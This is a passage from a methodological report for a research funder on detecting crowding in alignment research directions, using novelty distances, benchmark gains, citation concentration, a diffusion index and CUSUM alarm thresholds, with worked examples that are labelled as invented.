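The dispute is another reason, besides the five-year wait, for a funder not to use the index as an early warning. The dispute concerns all of science over 65 years, so a general decline would not be evidence that a particular alignment direction is crowded. The index would also tend to fall in any growing direction, whatever the quality of the work, because dozens of new teams cite the same founding papers, which enlarges the third group. A funder using the index for a retrospective evaluation should compare papers from the same year with similar numbers of references, and check every paper that appears to have no references.

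### Why novelty falls as a direction fills up

Distance from the nearest earlier paper has a similar problem. Just as an application in a larger round has more others to resemble, a paper in a fuller direction tends to have a closer neighbour, even if nobody has become less imaginative. If papers vary along *k* independent dimensions and spread randomly over a fixed region, the typical distance to the nearest one is proportional to

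n^(−1/k),

where *n* is the number of earlier papers. Ten times as many papers would reduce the distance by 68 per cent with two dimensions, 21 per cent with ten and 11 per cent with twenty. Embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions, but papers in the same direction probably vary along far fewer.

First-time combinations of concepts also run out. Fifty concepts can form only 1,225 pairs, so if earlier papers have used 1,000 of these, a new paper is unlikely to contain a new pair. New work can still be good when this happens. For example, a careful experiment showing that a popular method fails will lie very close to the papers it tests, but may be worth more than any of them.

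The funder can correct for crowding in the embedding space by also tracking a *comparison direction* that the programme did not name. This direction should have about as many papers as the funded one and have started at about the same time, since the first papers on any topic are far apart and later ones fill the gaps. Researchers should not be leaving it to join the funded direction, because their departure would change it too. The funder should choose the comparison direction before looking at the distances.

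| | Funded direction | Comparison direction |
|---|---|---|
| Papers before the programme | 100 | 110 |
| Papers two years later | 400 | 420 |
| Average distance before | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Average distance two years later | 0.075 | 0.0935 |
| Distance remaining | 75% | 85% |

*An invented example.*

Distance fell by 25 per cent in the funded direction, but a fall of 15 per cent would have been normal. Distance therefore ended about 12 per cent lower than it normally would have (1 − 0.75/0.85). If the two directions had grown at different rates, the funder could sample as many new papers from one as from the other, and do the same for earlier papers, before measuring.

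It is safer to use several comparison directions, because a single one may have had an unusual two years. Keeping 75 per cent of the distance would be a little low if three comparison directions had kept 80, 85 and 90 per cent, but unremarkable if they had kept 70, 85 and 95 per cent.

### Narrowing caused by AI tools

Research can also become narrower for reasons unrelated to a funder. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

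The researchers measured breadth by placing papers in an embedding space, sampling papers that did and did not use AI within each field, and measuring the diameter of the region each sample covered. The median diameter was 4.63 per cent smaller for papers that used AI. These papers covered a narrower range in all six sciences, and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. AI use was most common where data was abundant, which suggests that the tools drew people towards questions they could answer with existing datasets.

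Papers that cited the same AI work were also 22 per cent less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI work. Hao and colleagues call this "lonely crowds", in which people gather around a popular topic without using each other's results. For a funder, this is a worse sign than a small diameter, because the main justification for a surge is that later teams build on earlier ones' work.

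A funder should allow for this general narrowing before it blames a programme, but it can't just subtract 4.63 per cent. The study excludes computer science, where most alignment research belongs, and mostly covers older methods such as image-recognition networks, not today's AI assistants. It also compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, whereas a funder wants to know how a direction has changed over time. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish causation.

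The comparison direction solves most of this problem. If its researchers adopted AI tools at the same rate as those in the funded direction, the normal fall of 15 per cent in the example already includes any narrowing the tools caused, and subtracting more for the tools would count the effect twice. If adoption was much faster in the funded direction, part of the 12 per cent excess may still come from the tools.

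AI tools also make the paper an unreliable unit for measuring progress. If a team uses them to publish three papers instead of one but makes the same progress overall, the gain per paper falls by two thirds. A funder should therefore also calculate the gain per researcher or per pound.

### Language models as judges of novelty

A language model can read a paper alongside its closest predecessors and judge whether the difference matters, which a distance measure can't do. But automatic checks can accept far too much. The one in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* rejected a far smaller share of machine-written ideas than the experts did. Models have improved much since that 2025 study, so a funder should test the one it plans to use.

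One way to check a model's judgements of novelty is to have two experts independently rate about 100 papers as novel or incremental, then have the model rate the same papers and compare the results. The papers should be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise it may recognise a famous paper and judge it by its reputation.

Overall agreement between the model and the experts can be misleading. If the experts call 80 of the 100 papers incremental, a model that calls all 100 incremental will agree with them 80 per cent of the time without finding any of the novel papers. The funder should report how many of the 20 novel papers the model found and how many of the 80 incremental ones it wrongly called novel. It should also compare the model's agreement with each expert to the experts' agreement with each other, since the model can't match two experts who disagree.

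It is better to ask the model to name the closest earlier paper, quote the relevant passage and state what the new paper adds than to ask "Is this paper novel?" A person can check the specific answer in a few minutes, while the general question tends to produce an impression that confident writing may sway. If the funder changes models, it should run the new one on the old papers too, because a stricter model could otherwise make a direction's novelty appear to drop suddenly.

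### Gain per paper on a shared benchmark

Adversarial robustness is a useful test case because its researchers have agreed on a score. They try to build image classifiers that small, deliberate changes to a picture can't fool. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard for this work, *RobustBench*. Its largest section uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as horses and ships. The score is the percentage of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

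The table covers the 45 papers with models in one version of the leaderboard. It groups them by the year in each model's label, which is usually the year the paper first appeared.

| Year | Papers | Best score so far | Gain (points) | Gain per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 59.53% | – | – |
| 2020 | 16 | 65.87% | 6.34 | 0.40 |
| 2021 | 10 | 66.56% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 2022 | 5 | 66.56% | 0 | 0 |
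| 2023 | 5 | 71.07% | 4.51 | 0.90 |
| 2024 | 4 | 73.71% | 2.64 | 0.66 |

*Calculated from the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues.*

The gain per paper fell from 0.40 to 0.07 and then to zero by the end of 2022, but the following year five papers raised the record by 4.51 points, more than the 15 papers of the previous two years together. A funder judging the direction at the end of 2022 could easily have concluded that it was exhausted.

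Dry spells like this are normal because records become rarer even when the quality of papers stays constant. If every paper's score were an independent draw from the same distribution, the best of the first 36 papers would be equally likely to be any of them. The five papers from 2022 would have had a 5 in 36 chance, or 14 per cent, of setting a new record. One or two years without a record are therefore weak evidence of decline. The funder can also track the average score of each year's papers, which does not have this problem.

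More money may also explain part of the recovery. One of the leading 2023 papers trained its models on artificial pictures from better image generators. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work had used up to 50 million such pictures, while its own 2024 record in the table used 300 million. Gain per paper fully counts improvements bought with extra computing, but it omits other useful results in the same paper, such as matching the previous record with 20 per cent less computing for training.

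The number of papers is uncertain too, because the leaderboard includes only those with a suitable model. Carlini's (2018) reading list, last updated in November 2019, linked to a full list of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples, the altered inputs that fool a model. The full list had 13,697 entries when updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Dividing the growth in that list by the rise in the record since 2019 gives roughly 800 or 900 papers per point.

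That figure understates the field's productivity, because most of these papers were not trying to raise this score. Waseda University has continued the list, using a classifier to choose the papers, and its August 2026 entries include attacks on robots, chatbots and malware detectors. A funder should count only papers that attempt the benchmark, including any unsuccessful attempts it can find. Its own grant reports may be the best source for failed attempts.

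### Where the benchmark stops being informative

A benchmark can't measure progress beyond its own ceiling, which may be well below 100 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and extrapolated that scores would level off near 90 per cent, however much computing power researchers used. In a small study, people also scored about 90 per cent on pictures altered to fool the models, because roughly a tenth of the pictures had changed so much that their original labels no longer fitted. A model that scored 95 per cent would be matching some labels that people think are wrong.

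Gains are harder to make near a ceiling, so a funder can measure each one as a share of the remaining gap. The 2020 papers closed 21 per cent of the remaining gap to 90 per cent, and the 2023 papers closed 19 per cent. By this measure, total progress was about the same in both years, although 2023 had less than a third as many papers.

The score can also stop reflecting progress on the real problem long before it reaches the ceiling. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard attacks alter images so strongly that even simple software can detect the changes, which would stop most such attacks in practice. If that is right, some of the work in the table went into defending against an unrealistic threat.

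Higher robustness could also reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary classifiers and found that the robust ones were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model. But this trade-off doesn't explain the gains in the table, because the record-holders' accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose, from 89.7 per cent in 2019 to 93.7 per cent in 2024.

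By July 2026 the top score was 75.28 per cent, but Bunzel found that the newest model on RobustBench still dated from 2024. Researchers were still working in the field, since Waseda's list gained 2,806 papers in the year to September 2026. They may have given up on the benchmark, moved to newer problems or stopped submitting models. A funder who recorded zero gain for 2025 and 2026 would be measuring the lack of new entries on the leaderboard, and would need a newer benchmark to find out whether the research itself had slowed.

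## Citation concentration and how far results spread

Many directions have no shared benchmark, but researchers in all of them cite earlier papers, so a funder can use citations to see whose results people use. *Citation concentration* is how much a direction's citations go to a few papers. *Diffusion* is how far its results spread beyond the researchers who produced them and the topic they were working on. Concentration is easier to calculate, but low diffusion is better supported as a warning sign.

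### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the share of citations that goes to the top few papers. The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for income inequality, takes every paper into account. It is 0 if all papers have the same number of citations and close to 1 if one paper among many has nearly all of them. To calculate it, the analyst sorts the *n* papers from least to most cited and calls the *i*th paper's citations *x*ᵢ. The formula in *Trends in the production of scientific data analysis resources* is equivalent to

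G = Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) *x*ᵢ / (*n* × total citations).

The bracket gives each paper a weight. With ten papers, the weights rise from −9 to 9 in steps of two.

| Paper | Weight | One founding paper: citations | Weight × citations | Three dominant papers: citations | Weight × citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −7 | 1 | −7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 1 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | 2 | −6 | 1 | −3 |
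| 5 | −1 | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 3 | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 | 40 | 23 | 115 |
| 9 | 7 | 15 | 105 | 30 | 210 |
| 10 | 9 | 60 | 540 | 40 | 360 |
| Total | | 100 | 686 | 100 | 692 |

*Two invented directions with ten papers each.*

Dividing 686 and 692 by 10 × 100 gives both directions a Gini of 0.69, which is not unusual. *Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals* reports an average Gini of about 0.58 for the papers in a journal and 0.67 for those from an institution. *Three decades of recombinant human growth hormone research in children* found 0.69 for one small medical topic.

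The Gini also tends to be high when papers have had little time to collect citations. If ten papers share only five citations, at least five papers have none, and the Gini can't be lower than 0.5. The Gini tends to fall as citations accumulate, even if researchers' citing habits stay the same. A funder comparing two directions, or two years, should therefore randomly draw the same number of papers and citations from each.

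### Why one founding paper looks like concentration

A direction often starts with a paper that introduces its method. Everyone who uses the method cites that paper, whether there are three teams or thirty, so the direction's citations look concentrated from the start.

A funder can check for this by recalculating the Gini without the founding paper. In the first invented direction, it falls from 0.69 to 0.52. In the second, removing the most-cited paper raises it to 0.73, because two other papers still dominate. In a similar check in the growth-hormone study, the Gini fell only to 0.66 without the top five papers and 0.65 without the top ten, so a few landmark papers did not explain the inequality.

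Even the second direction may not be crowded, because its three dominant papers could be a dataset, a software library and a benchmark that every team needs. A more useful sign of crowding is that teams rarely cite one another's recent results. If thirty teams all cite the founding paper but never each other, they resemble the "lonely crowds" that Hao and colleagues found around popular work using AI. The funder can measure this by the share of citations that goes to papers less than two years old, excluding the founding paper and self-citations.

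### Large fields and their most-cited papers

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that citations become more concentrated when a field publishes more papers a year. Their main example is electrical and electronic engineering.

| Papers published that year | Citations to the top 0.1% | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
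|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans correlated the ranking of each field's 50 most-cited papers in one year with their ranking in the next. The correlation, which would be 1 if the order never changed, rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers kept getting as many citations each year, while citations to papers just outside the top 1 per cent fell by about 17 per cent a year.

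In a field with 1,000 papers a year, a paper that eventually reached the top 0.1 per cent most cited typically took nine years to get there, compared with less than one year in a field with 100,000. This suggests that papers in very large fields rarely become well known by gradually winning readers. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers may judge new work by its relation to famous papers, and that new ideas may arrive too fast for any to hold attention long enough to spread.

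Large fields also tend to be old, and age could produce some of the same patterns. Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* compares years within the same subject and adjusts for the passage of time. With those adjustments, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by only 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures imply a rise of about 0.25, so age and other differences between subjects probably account for more than half of the apparent effect of size.

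The adjusted effect would be almost undetectable in a small direction, since growth from 100 to 400 papers a year would raise the correlation by only about 0.05. A list of the 50 most-cited papers would also be an odd measure for a direction with only a few hundred papers. Chu and Evans say their study concerns fields and large subfields, and smaller specialities would need more precise methods of sorting papers.

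Their result may matter to alignment researchers more because they belong to machine learning, a very large field, than because of the size of their own direction. In the supplement, the same author becomes about 2 percentage points more likely to cite a top 1 per cent paper when the field is ten times larger. Alignment researchers may therefore rely on highly cited papers even when few people work on their direction. A funder should compare a direction's concentration with that of other machine-learning topics of similar age and size, rather than use whole-field figures as a threshold.

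### How the diffusion index works

The nearest thing to a tested warning for a single direction comes from biomedicine. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025), in *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, asked whether topics whose results stay within a small circle are more likely to suffer a sudden loss of citations. They calculated a *diffusion index* in five steps:

1. Place every paper in two embedding spaces. In the *scientific space*, papers with similar medical subject headings lie close together. In the *social space*, papers lie close together if they share authors or if their authors have collaborators in common.
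2. For each topic and year, list the citations that its papers received from work published in that year or the year before.
3. For each citation, calculate the distance between the citing and cited papers, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity.
4. Average the distances, separately for each space.
5. Compare each average with those of other topics of the same age in the same year.

Suppose a direction receives 80 citations from nearby groups at a distance of 0.2 and 20 from distant groups at 0.8. The average citation distance is (80 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.8) / 100 = 0.32. Two years later it receives 270 nearby citations and 30 distant ones, and the average falls to 0.26. Citations have tripled, but 190 of the 200 additional citations come from nearby groups.

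Embeddings can identify related papers that a comparison of subject headings would miss. For example, in the supplement to a 2023 preprint by Kang, Danziger and colleagues, two papers on regenerating heart muscle share only 13 per cent of their combined headings. Their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.844, so a citation between them counts as a short distance of 0.156.

### Heart stem cells and cancer immunotherapy

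Kang and colleagues illustrate the index with two famous papers. A 2002 paper from Piero Anversa's group reported evidence that the heart contains stem cells that might repair it. A 2000 paper by a team that included Tasuku Honjo concerned a brake on the immune system and helped lead to new cancer treatments.

| | Heart stem cells | Cancer immunotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Citations by the end of 2019 | 887 | 2,469 |
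| Share received in the first five years | 55.4% | 11.6% |
| Correlation between time and scientific distance | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Correlation between time and social distance | 0.01 | 0.47 |

The immunotherapy paper reached more distant teams and topics over time, and Honjo shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. The stem-cell paper kept roughly the same kind of audience. Outside researchers questioned its claims, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and a partner hospital recommended retracting more than 30 related papers because of false or fabricated data.

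The contrast illustrates the index well but is weak evidence that it works. Kang and colleagues chose the papers already knowing how each case turned out, and they calculated the correlations from citations up to 2019, which nobody could have done in 2007. Fabrication is also a different problem from crowding, because a direction can have too many teams even if all their results are correct.

### How well low diffusion predicted collapse

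The stronger evidence comes from 28,504 biomedical subfields containing nearly 1.9 million papers with more than 80 million citations. Each subfield consists of a paper by an eminent scientist and the articles that the medical database PubMed lists as similar. The median subfield had 102 papers by the end of 2019, according to the preprint's supplement, so these subfields are much closer in size to an alignment direction than the fields that Chu and Evans studied.

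For each year, Kang and colleagues calculated the change in a subfield's citations from two years earlier. They converted this change to a score by subtracting the subfield's average change and dividing by the standard deviation of its changes. They counted a score below −2.64, among the lowest 0.5 per cent of all subfield-years, as a collapse if the subfield's later scores were also negative on average. By this definition, 4,480 subfields, or 15.7 per cent, collapsed.

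Subfields with low social diffusion collapsed more often. By age 20, 22.5 per cent of subfields in the tenth with the lowest diffusion had collapsed, compared with 9.1 per cent in the tenth with the highest. After adjusting for size, growth, citations and other factors, a fall in diffusion from one standard deviation above average to one below raised the odds of collapse by 74 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval, 44 to 111 per cent).

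Subfields with low diffusion had 74 per cent higher odds of collapse than those with high diffusion. That is a large relative difference, but collapses were rare in any one year. If a subfield with high diffusion had a 0.4 per cent chance of collapsing in a given year, one with low diffusion would have a 0.7 per cent chance. Most subfields with low diffusion survived for decades.

The size of the effect also depends on how the analyst defines a subfield. The supplement reports the same analysis with other definitions, and the table gives the supplement's coefficients as the same two-standard-deviation comparison.

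| Definition of a subfield | Extra odds: low scientific diffusion | Extra odds: low social diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed's similar articles (main analysis) | 50% | 74% |
| The same, with each paper in only one subfield | 44% | 39% |
| Nearest papers in the scientific space | 68% | 27% |
| Twice as many nearest papers | 78% | 43% |

Low diffusion predicts collapse in every row, which is reassuring. But the finding that social diffusion matters more holds only in the first.

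Citation concentration predicted collapse much less well than diffusion did. In the main analysis, subfields with a higher Gini coefficient for recent citations were slightly less likely to collapse, and the Gini coefficient for all citations to date had no clear effect. Diffusion is the better choice for a funder who can track only one of the two measures. An increase from 15 to 25 per cent in the share of a subfield's papers written by eminent scientists was also associated with about 13 per cent higher odds of collapse.

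### How early the warning came

Kang and colleagues' main model relates each year's collapses to the diffusion index of the year before, so it tests prediction only one year ahead, although they write that tracking diffusion could reveal a collapse years ahead. Low diffusion may have been visible earlier, but the model does not show how well an earlier reading would have predicted a collapse.

A warning one year before a subfield collapses comes too late to prevent most of the spending. In the subfields that collapsed, the number of new grants acknowledged in papers peaked about seven years before the collapse, and in more than 80 per cent of them, papers still acknowledged new grants after it. People who had published in these subfields shortly before the collapse produced about three fewer papers in the next five years than those who had entered earlier, although some of that gap may reflect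 differences between the two groups.

Citations can also collapse for reasons other than oversubscription, such as researchers solving the problem or finding a better method. A crowded direction can keep its citations for years if its teams go on citing each other. The definition also uses a subfield's whole history to decide what counts as an extreme fall, so nobody could apply it to a young direction until much later. Low diffusion is therefore a reason to look more closely at a direction, but the 74 per cent does not measure extra odds that it has too many teams.

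### Using the index on preprints and forum posts

In a short account for general readers, also titled *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, the researchers call applying their work outside biomedicine a natural extension. Alignment research would be a difficult place to start, because nobody assigns subject headings to machine-learning preprints as librarians do for medical papers. Embeddings of abstracts could replace the headings.

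The social space is harder to rebuild because doing so requires knowing who wrote each paper, and many people on alignment forums use pseudonyms. Forum authors also link to earlier posts instead of citing them, and ordinary citation databases miss most of these links. A direction that spread mainly through forum posts would therefore appear not to have spread. Counting links would help, as long as the analyst left out passing mentions. Uptake inside AI companies may leave no public trace.

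Alignment is also a small community in which many researchers share employers, fellowships and funders, so social distances will be short in almost every research direction. A funder could compare directions with one another, as Kang and colleagues did with thousands of subfields, but the lowest tenth of twenty alignment directions would be only two.

A simpler version may be good enough. For each citation, the analyst records whether the citing team is *connected* to the cited one by a shared author, employer or recent co-author, and whether the two papers have the same main topic.

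| Source of citations | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Connected team, same topic | 90 | 280 |
| Connected team, other topic | 20 | 20 |
| Unconnected team, same topic | 60 | 80 |
| Unconnected team, other topic | 30 | 20 |
| All citations | 200 | 400 |
| Share from unconnected teams | 45% | 25% |
| Share from other topics | 25% | 10% |

*An invented example.*

Citations have doubled, but those from unconnected teams have risen only from 90 to 100, and those from papers on other topics have fallen from 50 to 40. The funder should ask why outsiders are not using the work. They may have tried the method and found that it fails, or may never have heard of it.

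Low figures are weaker evidence in the first year or two. Kang and colleagues accept that a small, tightly connected group may be needed to start a risky project. They also point out that a breast cancer treatment is no less valuable because it doesn't treat heart disease. Similarly, a test for sabotage by AI systems could be valuable even if only people working on sabotage cited it. Uptake by unconnected teams on the same topic is therefore a fairer measure for a specialised direction.

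### Why crowded topics earn more citations

Citation counts don't reliably identify the directions where more work is valuable, because new papers cite earlier ones and so raise the counts whatever anyone has discovered. Suppose a direction has 100 papers and each new paper cites ten of them. Fifty new papers will give the original 100 an average of five citations each, and 200 will give them twenty.

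Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026), in a set of conference slides titled *Academic Bubbles*, looked for this kind of reward in 857,025 papers on human genes from 1980 to 2018. Genetics suits the question because each gene is a clearly defined topic. The number of diseases that whole-genome studies link to a gene also gives a measure of its importance that does not depend on how popular it already is.

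Only 23 per cent of papers were about genes with fewer earlier publications than the median. After adjusting for the gene's importance, the journal and year, the type of disease and the lead researcher, those papers received about 0.2 fewer citations a year than papers on more heavily studied genes, which is about 7 per cent of the average of 2.85.

Well-studied genes might still be better topics in ways that the measure of importance misses. Lowery and colleagues therefore also compared genes that have a counterpart in mice with genes that don't. A counterpart makes a gene easier to study, which can attract researchers even if the gene matters no more for human disease. This comparison also showed a penalty for understudied genes, but the estimate of at least 6.9 citations a year is implausibly large, more than twice what the average paper receives. Experiments in mice may themselves attract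 citations, which would inflate the estimate, so the comparison supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

The slides also report that crowded areas attract a disproportionate share of researchers. Senior scientists and those employed directly by NIH, whose careers depend less on citations, chose less crowded genes. This fits the slides' theory that researchers keep working on a topic after bad news about its value because papers on it still get cited. *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives* (Bhattacharya and Packalen, 2020) likewise attributes slower scientific progress to changed incentives, including the growing use of citations to judge scientists.

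Papers on heavily studied genes received more citations from clinical research, though fewer from company patents, so crowding was not all waste. In the theory, rewarding every kind of research can also be the best available policy if people would otherwise do too little of it. But a funder who renews grants by raw citation counts will tend to send more money to directions that are already popular. It would be better to compare each paper's citations with those of other papers on the same topic from the same year, and to judge separately whether the topic needs more work.

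### Why a fixed threshold drifts

How far ideas normally spread also changes over time. In *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, Berkes and Gaetani (2026) followed 42,470 new biomedical concepts introduced between 1980 and 2009. They measured the median embedding distance between the papers that first used a concept and those that adopted it within ten years. This distance was about 0.06 lower for concepts introduced in 2009 than for those from 1980, roughly half a standard deviation.

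Distances would also shrink if all papers had become more alike. To test this, Berkes and Gaetani replaced the real adopters with random papers from the same years and subject areas. The distances then rose slightly, so growing similarity does not explain the decline. Berkes and Gaetani attribute part of the decline to more technical language. The share of common words in abstracts that introduced new concepts fell from 83.4 per cent in 1980–1994 to 79.3 per cent in 1995–2009.

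Suppose a funder had set a threshold in 1980 that flagged the 10 per cent of concepts with the narrowest spread. If the distances roughly followed a bell curve, the same threshold would have flagged about 21 per cent of the concepts from 2009. At that pace, spread would narrow by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation over a three-year programme, so the drift matters mainly when a funder takes its threshold from past decades.

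In their supplement, Kang and colleagues report drift in the opposite direction, with distances in their two spaces tending to grow over time. Papers from some years, such as 2004 and 2005, also seem to sit unusually far from others in the scientific space. Kang and colleagues therefore compared subfields only within the same year, and a funder should compare its directions the same way.

### How long citations take to arrive

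After five years, the stem-cell paper had about 490 citations and the immunotherapy paper about 290. A funder relying on citation counts would have wrongly preferred the stem-cell paper. The difference in how far the two papers spread appeared in later citations. Berkes and Gaetani waited ten years before judging how far a concept had spread.

The diffusion index needs two years of citations, so work from AISI's one-year grants, due around the beginning of 2027, will not have a full reading until the beginning of 2029. Databases add a further delay. *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers* shows citations to the most recent papers dropping off sharply, apparently because citation data enter the database late. An analyst who compares this year's papers with last year's could mistake the missing records for a loss of interest. The comparison should count the citations each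 paper received by the same age, such as 12 months, and leave out any period that the database does not yet cover properly.

A funder can measure citation concentration earlier by checking the reference lists in new applications. Suppose 40 applications in a second round concern a topic funded in the first. If nearly all cite the founding paper but only three cite anything by an unconnected first-round team, the new applicants are probably not yet building on the first-round teams' work. The first-round results may be too recent to have been cited much, and the funder can test this by checking how often applicants on other topics cite first-round work of the same age.

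## Setting an alarm threshold and checking its error rate

Every indicator moves a little from round to round by chance, so a funder needs to decide in advance how large a change should raise an alarm and estimate how often such alarms will be false.

### How much a share varies by chance

If a topic has 15 per cent of 800 applications, 120 teams have applied to work on it. A different number would probably have applied in another year, even with the same level of interest. If applicants choose their topics independently, the 95 per cent interval for a share *p* of *n* applications is roughly

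*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

which here is 15 per cent plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. Among 60 grants, a share of 15 per cent is nine grants, and the margin is 9 points either way. The list of grants therefore can't distinguish a minor topic from one that dominates the programme.

Comparing two rounds is harder still, because chance affects both shares. A rise from 15 per cent has to exceed about 3.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation if each round has 800 applications, or about 13 points if each has 60 grants.

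Applicants also influence one another. If colleagues tend to apply in groups of four with the same topic, 800 applications carry only as much information as 200 independent ones, and the margin doubles from 2.5 points to 5.

### Adding up the evidence from several rounds

A rule based only on the latest round can miss a slow rise. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence over time. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control, and *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes the standard version.

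The funder first chooses a normal share, *p*₀, and a higher share that it would want to know about, *p*₁. If *x* of the *n* applications in a round are on the topic, the round's score is

score = *x* ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (*n* − *x*) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)).

The score is positive when the count fits the higher share better than the normal one. The funder then updates a running total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score).

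The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't hide a later rise. The alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. If the share never changes, a threshold of ln γ makes the average wait for a false alarm at least γ rounds.

Suppose a funder receives 100 applications each quarter, and that 10 per cent on the topic is normal and 15 per cent is worrying. The score for a round with *x* applications on the topic is then about 0.463*x* − 5.72, which is positive when *x* is at least 13. For the average wait before a false alarm to be at least ten years, or 40 rounds, the funder needs γ = 40 and a threshold of ln 40 = 3.69.

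| Round | Applications on the topic | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1.55 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 8 | −2.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | −0.63 | 0 |
| 5 | 14 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 15 | 1.22 | 1.98 |
| 7 | 13 | 0.30 | 2.28 |
| 8 | 16 | 1.69 | 3.97 (alarm) |

*An invented example.*

The alarm sounds in round 8, although no single round looks remarkable. A rule applied to each round separately, with the same limit on false alarms, would have needed 17 applications in one round to trigger an alarm.

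The average delay in detecting a real change is roughly the threshold divided by the average score at the new share. Here that is 3.69 / 1.22, or about three rounds. Because the threshold is a logarithm, doubling the minimum average wait for a false alarm to twenty years would add only about half a round of delay. A funder with one large round a year hardly needs a running total, since a 15 per cent share of 800 applications would score 9.8 in that one round. The method is more useful for small, frequent rounds or monthly counts of preprints.

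The guarantee depends on knowing the normal share. If that share were really 12 per cent instead of 10, the same threshold would give a false alarm about once every 17 rounds, by a standard approximation. An error of this size is easy to make, because a share of 10 per cent measured on 400 earlier applications has a margin of error of 3 points. A funder can simulate rounds with several plausible normal shares and choose a threshold that works for all of them.

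Analysts usually reset the total after an alarm. Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, propose letting it continue but capping it so that it can fall quickly once the share returns to normal. This would suit a funder that also wants to know when a surge has ended.

### Finding when a surge began

Burst detection is another common method. Kleinberg (2002) developed it in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* to organise his e-mail, and adapted it to conference papers, which arrive in batches as applications do. The method assumes that a topic is always in either a normal state or a burst, and finds the sequence of states that best explains the counts. It penalises each move into a burst, so that one busy round doesn't count as a surge.

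In Kleinberg's usual settings, the normal share is the topic's average over the whole series, the burst share is twice that, and the penalty is the logarithm of the number of batches. With these settings, the method would find no burst in the invented series. The surge itself raises the average share to 12.4 per cent, so a round would need at least 19 applications on the topic to look more like a burst than a normal round.

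A funder can avoid this by taking the normal share from rounds before the programme. With 10 and 15 per cent as the two shares, the scores are the same as in the table. The scores for rounds 5 to 8 add up to 3.97, more than the penalty of ln 8 = 2.08, so the method finds a burst that began in round 5. If the funder had run it after every round, it would have found the burst in round 6, two rounds before the CUSUM alarm, but only because the penalty was lower than the CUSUM threshold. The method also doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms, so it is safer to use CUSUM to raise the alarm and burst detection to date the start of the surge.

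Both methods can also pick up changes in wording if the counts come from keywords. Kleinberg found a burst of "base" and "bases" in the titles of database papers from the late 1970s, largely because many authors then wrote "data base" as two words.

### Watching many topics at once

A funder that watches twenty topics has twenty chances of a false alarm in each round. If a threshold guarantees an average wait of 40 rounds before a false alarm on one topic, it guarantees an average wait of only about two rounds before a false alarm on any of the twenty.

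Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, analyse a simple correction. If the funder watches *K* series and will accept an average of β false alarms per round, it sets the threshold for each series at ln(*K*/β). For twenty topics and one false alarm in 40 rounds, the threshold is ln 800 = 6.68. The topics do not have to be independent, which matters because their shares add up to 100 per cent, so a rise in one lowers others.

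| Series watched | Threshold | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| One topic | 3.69 | 3.0 rounds |
| The five topics named in a call | 5.30 | 4.3 rounds |
| Twenty topics | 6.68 | 5.5 rounds |
| Five indicators for each of twenty topics | 8.29 | 6.8 rounds |

*Delays assume that every series gives as much evidence per round as the one in the example.*

Monitoring every direction and indicator would more than double the delay, so a funder should decide which few matter most before the programme opens. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also point out that any rule with a finite average wait will raise a false alarm if monitoring continues for long enough. The funder should therefore state its error rate per year or per round.

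### A test on conference papers

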